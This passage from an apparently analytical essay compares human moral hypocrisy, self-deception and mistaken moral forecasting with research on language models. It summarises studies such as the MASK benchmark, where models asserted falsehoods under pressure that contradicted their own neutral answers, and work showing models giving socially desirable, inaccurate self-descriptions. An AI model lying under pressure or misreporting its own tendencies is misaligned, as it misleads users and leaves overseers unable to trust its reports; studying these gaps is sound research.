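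In another version, the researchers kept the mirror but did not mention equal chances beforehand. Some of the cheating came back, and 4 of 14 participants said that the most moral choice was to give oneself the better task, a principle nobody had proposed in the earlier trials. Batson and his colleagues took this as further hypocrisy, since people who could not avoid comparing their conduct with a moral standard had picked one that their conduct would meet.

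Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong. She imagines two people kneeling to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and noticing an expensive bracelet at the same moment. They might well toss a coin for it. But if one arrives first and sees the bracelet alone, few would say she owes the latecomer an equal chance. Batson's participants resemble the person who arrived first, and they may have endorsed equal chances mainly because the experimenter raised the subject. On this reading, those who took the better task without flipping a coin had not betrayed a value of their own. The objection is weaker for those who flipped the coin and ignored the result, because they had chosen the fair procedure themselves.

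The groups in these experiments were also small. A related finding, that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments, did not replicate when 25 laboratories repeated the experiment. The original participants reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles after the reminder, but in the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, those given the chance to cheat reported solving 0.11 more. The replication didn't test the mirror, but it is a reason to repeat the mirror experiments with much larger groups.

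### Self-deception

In self-deception, a person believes a flattering account of herself because she wants it to be true. The accountant may have thought about her record just long enough to find an excuse for each lapse, and then sincerely told her friend that she would report the fraud. An innocently mistaken person would have made the same prediction, but with no motive for getting it wrong.

Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, describes an experiment that tested whether people can both know and not know something about themselves. Participants listened to recorded voices while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when people encounter themselves. The response to their own voice was the same whether or not they identified it as theirs. The researchers concluded that people had recognised the voice unconsciously even when they sincerely said it was someone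 else's. A skin response is very different from a belief about one's honesty, but the experiment suggests that evidence of self-deception might combine a sincere report with a sign that the person has better information.

If people use flattering accounts to permit themselves to do something, they should behave differently when those accounts are harder to construct. Bersoff (2001), in *Why good people sometimes do bad things*, overpaid participants and recorded who pointed out the mistake. Fewer kept the money when he made keeping it harder to justify. Participants' professed moral attitudes did not predict who would keep it.

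Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, applied the same idea to Batson's task. Students in China could assign two tasks directly or let a computer draw for them. The draw always gave them maths problems instead of a picture game, so anyone who chose the draw and then reported taking the game had cheated. Of 211 students, 157 chose the draw. In a neutral mood, students who had to remember a difficult string such as "f594jn8" cheated less than those who had to remember seven identical characters. This difference vanished among students who had first looked at upsetting pictures. Sun and colleagues think remembering the harder string left students with too little attention to rationalise, but these students may also have just copied down what was on the screen.

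*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (2014) reports evidence against self-deception from three studies with 256 participants in total. In the third, people were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, and the paper concludes that they were not deceiving themselves. Anyone who accepts a coin flip *because* she can override it has foreseen what she will do if she loses, so her self-model is more accurate than her show of fairness suggests. Some people may have disliked the binding flip without thinking that far ahead, but of all these results, this one comes closest to showing that people know better. In the first two studies, people who valued conformity also tended to be more hypocritical, as we would expect if they wanted to look moral to others.

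The everyday charge of hypocrisy ignores this difference. As Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out, it assumes that the hypocrite either is aware of the inconsistency or should be. The second case includes the self-deceiver, who is self-ignorant but also misreports if she has information that contradicts her account. The difference between self-deception and innocent error matters most when someone tries to correct the speaker. An innocently mistaken accountant who reads a list of her past silences will probably revise the forecast of her own behaviour, while a self-deceiving one has a reason to explain each silence away.

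### Why a language model might give the approved answer

Suppose a user asks a language model whether it would tell him that his business plan was bad. Human raters will probably prefer "Yes, I would be honest with you" to "Probably not, if you seemed attached to it". The raters see this reply, but not what the model does when a user shows it a bad plan. Training on their ratings then makes the preferred reply more likely, whether or not the model would actually be honest.

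This is a good reason to distrust the reply, but it does not establish that the model is withholding anything. Human impression managers have to know what they are hiding, whereas a model would learn to give the approved answer whether or not it had accurate information about its own flattery.

The standard early evidence of approval-seeking in models is *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to stress and negative feelings). They varied how many questions the model saw at once, starting a new conversation for each batch. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 3.25 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism when it saw one question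 at a time, and 4.20 and 2.02 when it saw 20. The average shift towards the desirable end across all five traits was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

The models' answers probably shifted because they could identify the test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised that the questions came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as giving it five questions, even when it saw only one. Part of the shift came from the wording of the questions, since it fell by about half when every question was in reversed form.

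GPT-4's answers to single questions could be non-committal just as easily as frank, because their averages all lay between 2.87 and 3.64 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. Salecha and colleagues did not compare either set of answers with behaviour. Their results show that the self-description changed with the apparent purpose of the question, but not that either version was true.

The models in that experiment are now several generations old. *The Personality Trap* (2026) finds support for treating personality tests of language models as valid and reliable, but warns that part of what they measure may be self-presentation. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about reading a mismatch as insincerity. It compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings often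 disagreed when a model had to pick one value from every pair, but agreement rose for many models when they could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so much of its apparent insincerity came from having to choose between values when it had no firm preference.

### Contradicting one's own answer under pressure

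*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models misreport what they believe. Earlier tests of "honesty" had mostly measured whether a model's answers were correct, so a model could score better just by knowing more. MASK compared what a model asserted under pressure with what the same model said without that pressure.

One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone who would like the rate to be lower. The researchers also ask the model about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. Another language model works out which version of the proposition each answer supports. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat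 them as the model's belief, and they count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They do not count evasive replies as lies, or cases where the neutral answers disagree.

Across about 1,500 examples, the ten models in the main comparison had lying rates ranging from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. Human labels for a sample of 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

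Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked about what it had said. In 83.6% of cases, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict on whether it had lied, so in most cases it could still give the accurate answer once the pressure had gone.

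Another of their results counts against a purely cynical reading of professed values. They had models choose between imagined outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes lied less under pressure, with a correlation of about −0.52 on the weaker of two measures. If these preferences had been only show, they should not have predicted lying.

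MASK shows that a language model can misreport the world by asserting things that its own neutral answers contradict. The accountant was talking about herself, to protect her own reputation, whereas many of the MASK prompts put the model in a position more like a press officer's. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of prompt. In one, the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. In another, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into these situations and did not check for it separately.

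### Finding the withheld self-model

Attributing a gap between professed values and behaviour to insincerity requires evidence that the speaker has a more accurate self-model than the one she professes, and that she withholds it. A flattering error in her self-description is not enough, since self-ignorance and self-deception also produce such errors. A motive to look good is not enough either, because she could want to look good and still be wrong about herself.

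MASK's method does not transfer easily to questions about the self. A neutral question about the poverty rate has no flattering answer, so the model's reply is a reasonable guide to what it has learned. But the question "Would you give up a correct answer if a user insisted?" has an approved answer, however neutrally a researcher asks it. To show that Llama-3.3-70B's constant denial was misreporting, researchers would have to get a better estimate from the same model in another way and check it against how often the model actually gave in.

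## Two further views: failure to act on a known value, and no stable value to report

The accountant's conduct could also fall short of her professed value without her being mistaken about herself or pretending. She may know that she tends to keep quiet, or she may have had no settled view about reporting colleagues until her friend asked.

### Knowing that one will fail

People show weakness of will when they judge that one course of action is best, are free to take it, and deliberately do something else. A smoker who has concluded that he should stop may light a cigarette while still thinking that he shouldn't. Greek philosophers called this *akrasia*. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that it never happens. On his view, the smoker must believe, at least for the moment, that the cigarette is the better choice. Aristotle objected that this plainly conflicts with how people behave.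 If Aristotle is right, the accountant can look at the faked claims, think that she ought to report them, and close the file anyway.

Batson, whose coin experiments tested for hypocrisy, also considered a more charitable explanation, which he called *overpowered integrity*. A person sincerely intends to be fair, but self-interest overpowers that motive once she sees what she would have to give up. Some people may have flipped the coin in good faith, then ignored the result when it gave them the dull task. The study in which people accepted a coin flip only if they could fudge it counts against this explanation, because someone acting in good faith would not need that option.

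Under either account, the person may or may not foresee her failure, though someone who has given way many times before often will. If the accountant knew her own weakness and her friend asked what she would do, she would answer, "I ought to report him, but I probably won't." Her forecasts across many different situations would have a signed bias near zero, and she would know in which situations she was most likely to give way. An accountant who didn't know her own weakness would endorse honesty in the same words but get the forecast wrong. Researchers therefore need to ask for forecasts as well as endorsements to tell the two accountants apart.

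Known weakness is unlikely to explain much of the obedience in the Amsterdam experiment, because hardly anyone in the survey group expected to obey. Unless most of them were hiding what they expected, they did not foresee how people like them would behave. Weakness and self-ignorance can also occur together. A student may have obeyed because he was too weak to refuse, and mispredicted his behaviour because he did not know he was weak.

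The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. An accountant who already knows that she avoids confrontation would learn nothing from a list of the times she kept quiet. She would do better to remove the need for confrontation, for instance by having software check every expense claim.

### How far intentions move behaviour

Psychologists have studied failures to act on intentions for decades, mostly by measuring what people intend and then what they do. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that this kind of correlation cannot tell us how much changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. For example, people who have run every week for years both intend to run next week and do so, and habit might explain both the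 intention and the running.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collects 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

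If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but a higher behaviour score than only about 64%. The change in behaviour was a little over half the size of the change in intention (0.36 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.55). Prestwich (2015) takes this to mean that people have less intentional control over their behaviour than the correlations had suggested.

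Weakness of will would produce a shortfall like this, but so would forgetting, illness or a lack of opportunity. Prestwich describes an analysis by Orbell and Sheeran that sorts people into four groups according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. The accountant belongs in the group that intended to act but did not. That group can include both people who expected to fail and people who were surprised when they did, because someone can intend to do something without expecting to do it. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to ask, "How likely is it that you will do this?"

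### Values that take shape when someone asks

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had simply been reporting a settled preference, their choices and prices should have favoured the same bet. Results like this led psychologists to argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind.

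Perhaps the accountant had never weighed honesty against a colleague's job. When her friend asked about faked expense claims, she thought of fraud and said she would report it. If he had asked, "Would you get someone sacked over a few taxi fares?", she might have said no, just as sincerely. On this view, neither answer reported her real value, because she had not formed one.

She will still act in one way or another, however, so her forecasts can be right or wrong. If she knew how unsettled her preferences were, she would say that what she would do depended on who the colleague was and how the matter came up. The constructed-preference view therefore makes a mismatch between professed values and behaviour less surprising, but it does not excuse a confident false forecast.

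### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much the available answers affect this kind of mismatch in language models. Their 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models. The researchers found a model's *stated* ranking by presenting the values in pairs, in five different wordings, and asking which should take priority. They found its *revealed* ranking by giving it dilemmas with two possible actions, such as one where it is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. The researchers then used a scoring system borrowed from chess to turn these results into a ranking.

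They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* values without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Forcing a model to choose can make this number misleadingly low. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness above privacy, justice and creativity but has no preference among those three. Forced to decide, it might rank them 2, 3, 4 in the abstract and 4, 3, 2 in the dilemmas. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The two rankings seem to have little in common, although the model acted on the only preference it had.

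Many models had few firm preferences. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions, the 24 models gave those answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. Leaving these answers out raised the correlations, as it did for Llama-3.1-405B. Among 16 models with scores on a capability index, the more capable ones then had better-matched rankings (a rank correlation of 0.58). There had been no significant link when choices were forced on both sides.

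The researchers then also allowed the same neutral answers in the dilemmas, and the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. Some versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, and Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. This left too few firm choices to rank 16 values reliably, so the low correlations do not show that the models reversed their values.

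"It depends" can express a settled view, so the models' many neutral answers do not prove that they have no stable values. Someone who would break a confidence to save a life, but not to win an argument, has a stable attitude to privacy and is right not to rank it in the abstract. This explanation is less convincing for the dilemmas, where the model has the details and still declines to choose. It may be indifferent, or training may have taught it to avoid taking sides on moral questions. Adding decisive details to the dilemmas would help distinguish these explanations, because a model whose values depend on circumstances should then begin to choose consistently.

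In another experiment that bears on the weakness-of-will view, the researchers put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. If a model held those values and merely failed to apply them, the reminder should have helped. A few small models improved slightly, but many got worse, including those in Anthropic's Claude family. The length of the list may be part of the reason. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

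### Stable answers that depend on the kind of question

Language models can have very consistent preferences when the kind of question stays the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. The researchers used some of the choices to score each outcome, then used the scores to predict the remaining choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and topic. A model that made up its preferences afresh for each question could not be so predictable.

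The consistency often disappears when the kind of question changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard tests of preferences with choices in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about a partner's payoff in the tests than in the games, and every model put a high weight on the environment in the tests but a substantially lower one in the games.

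Two kinds of self-report can disagree even before any behaviour is measured. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about the same tendencies through statements to rate, such as ones beginning "I tend to", and through short scenarios with four possible responses. The average correlation between the two was −0.07, so a model that scored as unusually cautious on one could score anywhere on the other.

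### Do models' self-reports predict what they do?

Contreras mainly wanted to know whether the rated statements predict behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly used personality tests written for people, which may measure traits that mean little for a language model. He therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which he called responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all of them on the same five qualities, and a panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300.

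The human and model raters agreed moderately well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings. Unreliable ratings explain little of this low correlation, since perfect self-reports could still have reached correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it far more guarded.

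Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40, but with so few models this result is uncertain. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who relied on model raters would have wrongly thought the self-reports fairly accurate.

These correlations are across models, so they depend on all the models using the rating scale in the same way. A cautious model and a reckless one could both choose "agree" for "I tend to be careful", each by its own standard. Contreras's results show that self-ratings are a poor way to pick out the most cautious model, but not that any one model would wrongly predict whether it will refuse a particular request.

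In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked within single models instead and found much closer agreement, at least for advice. They asked five unnamed frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible recipients of a donation. In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. For each model, the rank correlation between its preferences and its advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlation was still between 0.80 and 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

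The agreement was much weaker when the behaviour had less in common with the question. The researchers told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one tended to do the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, the researchers found no significant effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

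Contreras therefore disagrees less with Slama's team than their headline results suggest. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, so a model can give consistent advice without knowing anything about its own behaviour. A model's rating of its own guardedness is much less closely related to its reply to an everyday request. A stated preference for one charity also doesn't include a claim that the model would read more carefully on that charity's behalf.

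### Specific intentions and separate conversations

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied how closely their questions matched the behaviour by comparing the Big Five questionnaire with one based on the theory of planned behaviour, which covers attitudes and intentions towards a specific act. A Big Five item might be about whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a specific item might be about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. In people, specific intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, whereas correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

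The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: a risky card game, tests of conformity to a group and of honesty about confidence, and a sorting test of implicit bias. They ran each model under about 54 conditions, varying its background instructions, the randomness of its answers and which of two opposite policies the questions were about. The correlations measure whether a model's behaviour changed along with its self-report across these conditions.

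When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 over the first three tasks. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks. The researchers then moved the task into a new conversation that did not include the model's earlier answers. The last column below compares a model's behaviour in the two settings.

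| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risky card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For conformity, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared. The models described themselves fairly consistently in the two settings (0.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answering the questionnaire had influenced what the models did next. The self-report had seemed accurate because it helped produce the behaviour it described. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations.

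The comparison with people is harsh in one respect, because a person can remember an intention stated days earlier, but a model in a new conversation cannot. Separate conversations are still the relevant test of how a model will treat its users, because users do not start by giving it a questionnaire. Even within one conversation, a good match is not guaranteed. In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) gave models questionnaires about privacy, helping others and data sharing in a single session, and found that the consistency of their answers varied widely between models.

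The implicit-bias result is stable, but the correlation between what the models said and what they did was negative (−0.66). The more strongly a model said that it intended to sort without bias, the more its answers followed stereotypes. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal, and they count it as support for their theory. Taking the models at their word would still mislead a reader about which ones were more biased.

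The team also tried giving models a more definite identity, using 30 descriptions of invented characters. This generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

### When the subject matches and the answers still differ

A mismatch of subject cannot explain every poor result. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned these into claims about advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented", and wrote scenarios to test each one. In every scenario, a user asks for advice on a dilemma with two options, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people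 checked each scenario, and 2,262 remained. When the researchers deliberately paired scenarios with the wrong statements, the checkers rejected 87% of them, compared with 8% normally, so they were evidently paying attention to the match.

Ten people then said which option they would prefer in each scenario, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times. To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers kept only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed, since a model might reasonably depart from its general rule when one option was clearly better. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Self-reports did not match advice much better when statements were compared within each model. For several traits, the models' advice tended to give less support to the statements they endorsed more strongly.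 Taubenfeld and colleagues warn against treating this as a stable reversal and take it only as a sign that the self-reports did not predict the advice.

This is the strongest evidence here that models' self-descriptions are unreliable even when the subject matches. But the questions still differed in form, because the models rated a general rule and then had to recommend exactly one option, without hedging, in no more than two sentences. The scenarios were also written as hard choices, with some reason to pick the impulsive option. A person can sincerely advise people to think before they act and still tell a friend to take a good offer before it expires. Across the scenarios, human participants preferred the impulsive option about 42% of the time. The researchers did not report how impulsive those people considered themselves, so we cannot tell whether they would have shown a similar gap.

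### How much of a gap could come from mismatched questions?

Mismatched questions could account for most of the measured gap in some cases and very little in others. Llama-3.1-405B's two rankings matched much better when it no longer had to invent preferences in the abstract questions. On Kocielnik's honesty task, the specific questions reached 0.53 even in separate conversations, while no Big Five trait predicted behaviour. A researcher using only the Big Five would have found almost no connection between what the models said and did, and would have been wrong to blame their self-models. On conformity, by contrast, better questions seemed to help only while the answers remained in view. Better-matched questions also left a gap in Taubenfeld's advice scenarios.

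Attributing whatever remains of the gap to self-ignorance would be a mistake. These correlations can miss a constant error, such as always understating a harmful tendency. Ratings on a five-point or seven-point scale also cannot show whether a model overstates or understates a tendency, because "agree" does not correspond to any particular rate of behaviour. A self-rating of 2 out of 7 for impulsiveness does not specify how often the model will recommend an impulsive purchase, so no count of its recommendations can prove the rating wrong. To test the self-model, a researcher would have to ask the model to predict what it would do in a particular choice and score that prediction against what it does in fresh conversations.

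## How far people mispredict their own moral conduct

Moral forecasting means predicting one's own conduct where a moral value is at stake, as the accountant did when she told her friend that she would report a colleague. Psychologists who have compared such forecasts with what people then do have found large errors, though people do not always overestimate how well they will behave.

In some of these studies, people predict their own behaviour, such as students predicting whether they will vote. In others, people say what they would choose in an imaginary situation. These choices are usually predictions too, but some people may think the question is about what they *ought* to do.

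### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) found the largest error of this kind in a laboratory experiment in Cambridge, reported in *What we say and what we do*. Each participant received a £20 note and learned that a volunteer in a nearby room was about to get 20 electric shocks. For each shock, the participant could pay up to £1. Paying the full pound cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at its strongest. At the end, a random draw could multiply the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant might go home with £200.

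To make this believable, the researchers had participants meet the volunteer, feel a mild shock themselves, and watch the volunteer's hand after each choice on what seemed to be a live video. In fact, the volunteer was working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings of shocks given earlier.

The 20 people who made these choices for real kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Everyone in the real group kept some of the money, but only 7% of the readers said they would keep any.

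The researchers also described the task to 88 other people and asked whether future participants would do more or less harm when the choice was real than when it was imaginary. Of the 88, 74% expected people to keep less money in the real version, when in fact people kept more. They seem to have shared a mistaken theory about how people behave when someone else's pain is real. Self-flattery doesn't explain the error, because the question was about other people.

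FeldmanHall and colleagues left out four people who expressed serious doubts about the set-up. The 15 who believed it most firmly kept £11.75 on average, close to the average for the whole real group. This suggests that people didn't keep the money mainly because they suspected nobody was getting hurt.

### Were the two choices comparable?

The real and imaginary choices also differed in format. Participants facing the real choice made 20 separate decisions and could pay any amount up to £1 each time. The readers had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money at the expense of the other person's welfare. The average and spread of their answers match what we would get if two of the 26 readers had kept all £20 and the other 24 had kept nothing, so they probably treated the question as all or nothing.

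This makes the contrast between 100% and 7% misleading. On average, the real participants gave up £7.48, more than a third of their money, to reduce the other person's pain. A reader who correctly expected to make the same compromise had no natural way to say so. If she chose "spend it" as the closest answer, she would appear in the results as someone who had badly overrated her own kindness. The wording also drew attention to the moral downside of keeping the money, which people doing the real task had to notice for themselves.

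The researchers told the real participants that the study was about economic decisions, whereas the readers imagined taking part in a psychology experiment. Women made up 18 of the 26 readers but only 9 of the 20 real participants, although the difference in money kept remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The groups were too small to measure that difference precisely, and the data are compatible with a true value anywhere between about £8 and £14. Even £8 is a large difference, so chance is a much less serious worry than the mismatch between the tasks.

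### Adding detail to an imaginary choice

In a second study, the researchers made the imaginary choice more and more like the real one.

| Version | Participants | How people chose | Met the volunteer and felt a shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description (first study) | 26 | One written answer | No |
| Longer description | 63 | Written answer | No |
| Trial by trial | 18 | 20 choices on a computer | No |
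| Near-real | 15 | 20 choices on a computer | Yes |
| Real (first study) | 20 | 20 choices on a computer | Yes |

The money and shocks were imaginary in every version except the last. People kept more at each step down the table until the near-real version, where the amount was almost the same as in the real one. (The three new groups add up to 96 people, although the paper gives the total as 93. Its statistical test fits 96, so the 93 is probably a slip.)

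FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people given a bare description have to imagine most of the situation, and that they then fall back on the rule against harming others. That would also explain the accountant's mistake at lunch, when she pictured the fraud but not the colleague or the meeting. On this view, her self-model mispredicts because she applies it to a situation she has imagined in too little detail.

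The near-real result does not fit the researchers' explanation of their first study, which was that actual "money on the table" had overridden people's reluctance to do harm. Participants in the near-real version behaved the same way with no real money at stake. Meeting the volunteer and working through the choices may have helped them see what they would really do. But they also knew that nobody would be hurt, so their choices may have matched the real ones for a different reason, which is that they treated the task as a game in which keeping imaginary pounds was the obvious way to win.

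The change in answer format could also have caused part of the shift, since people went from written answers to 20 adjustable payments halfway through the series. Researchers could test this by giving people the short description and letting them name any amount between £0 and £20.

### Cheating less than forecast

Teper (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, found an error in the opposite direction. Students at the University of Toronto took a test of 15 tedious sums and would earn $5 for getting at least ten right. The experimenter told them that a software fault would show the answer to any sum if they pressed the space bar, and they believed that nobody could find out if they did. A second group was told of the same opportunity and went through the same sums, saying for each whether they would look at the answer. A third group took the test with no way to cheat.

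The forecasters expected to cheat on 4.82 of the 15 sums (32%), but the students who took the test cheated on only 0.96 (6%). The forecasters therefore overpredicted cheating by about 26 percentage points. An earlier pilot study, in which forecasters gave a single total instead of answering for each sum, found a difference of about the same size.

The forecasters had seen every sum and knew how the fault worked, but Teper attributes their mispredictions to lacking the feelings that went with the task. Sensors recorded how strongly the students' hearts contracted, how much their heart rates varied with breathing, and how much their palms sweated. The students believed that the recording had stopped.

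Compared with the forecasters, the students who could cheat had stronger heart contractions, sweated more, and showed a rise in the breathing-related measure, which reflects activity in the calming branch of the nervous system. They also differed from the students who could not cheat on the two heart measures. The Association for Psychological Science's press summary, *Are We More—or Less—Moral Than We Think?*, treats the arousal as unique to the moral dilemma. The sweating results don't support this, because the students who could not cheat did not sweat significantly less than those who could.

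A statistical analysis suggested that arousal explained much of the difference in cheating. Controlling for sweating and the breathing-related measure together reduced the estimated gap between forecasters and test-takers from 5.59 sums to 1.34. (The 5.59 is larger than the difference in averages because equipment problems and human error left fewer students in this analysis.) But the analysis combined calm forecasters, who predicted a lot of cheating, with aroused test-takers, who did little of it. Combining them produces a link between arousal and honesty even if arousal had no effect on what anyone did.

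One of the paper's footnotes also contains an unresolved inconsistency. The difference in cheating is reported as still significant without the students whose physical measurements failed, but the statistic printed beside that claim is not significant. Even so, the pilot study makes it unlikely that the whole effect was due to chance.

### Changing what forecasters think they feel

In *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts* (2015), Teper, Tullett and colleagues followed up by trying to change people's forecasts instead of only measuring arousal. In the first of three studies, forecasters again predicted more cheating than test-takers committed. Some forecasters received false feedback suggesting that their bodies were highly aroused, and their forecasts were closer to how the test-takers behaved.

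In the second study, forecasters who attributed their arousal to something unrelated predicted more cheating. In the third, people who were generally more aware of their emotions predicted less cheating. These results suggest that forecasters base their predictions on what they believe they are feeling, and predict more cheating when they do not connect any strong feeling with the act.

The false-feedback result is better evidence than the original physical measurements, because the feedback changed what some forecasters believed about their own arousal. But it doesn't prove that the feedback improved their self-models. A student who is told that her heart is racing at the thought of cheating may decide that cheating is worse than she had thought, and give a more respectable answer. That answer would be more accurate here only because students cheated very little.

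A harder test would use a situation in which emotion makes people behave worse than they expect, such as the job interview in which fear seems to have kept women from challenging a sexist interviewer. If forecasters were really learning about themselves, feedback suggesting that they were afraid should make their forecasts less flattering.

### Why errors in both directions matter

The idea that people mispredict their conduct only to look good, to others or to themselves, can explain why the readers in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study said they would give up nearly all the money. It explains the Toronto result much less well, because someone trying to look good would be unlikely to say she would cheat on five sums if she expected to cheat on one.

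A defender of the flattery account could reply that the forecasters did not think pressing a space bar was very wrong, or that they wanted to seem frank. The students who took the test may also have behaved well because they were wearing electrodes and were not quite sure that nobody was watching. That would explain their honesty, but not why the forecasters failed to predict it. These results therefore count against flattery as the only source of error, though people might still flatter themselves about charity while making some other mistake about cheating.

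The self-ignorance view is consistent with errors in both directions, since calm people may fail to foresee either the guilt that will restrain them or the desire that will tempt them. Explanations like this are easy to fit afterwards, but Teper predicted the direction in advance, reasoning that feelings such as guilt would discourage cheating. The Association for Psychological Science also quotes her suggestion that a $100 reward might have produced emotions strong enough to override the nervousness about cheating. Repeating the experiment with rewards of $5 and $100 would test whether the error changes direction. In the Cambridge experiment, which had a possible prize of £200, people behaved worse than imagined, but it differed from the Toronto experiment in too many other ways for us to attribute this to the size of the prize.

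### Flowers, votes and cooperation

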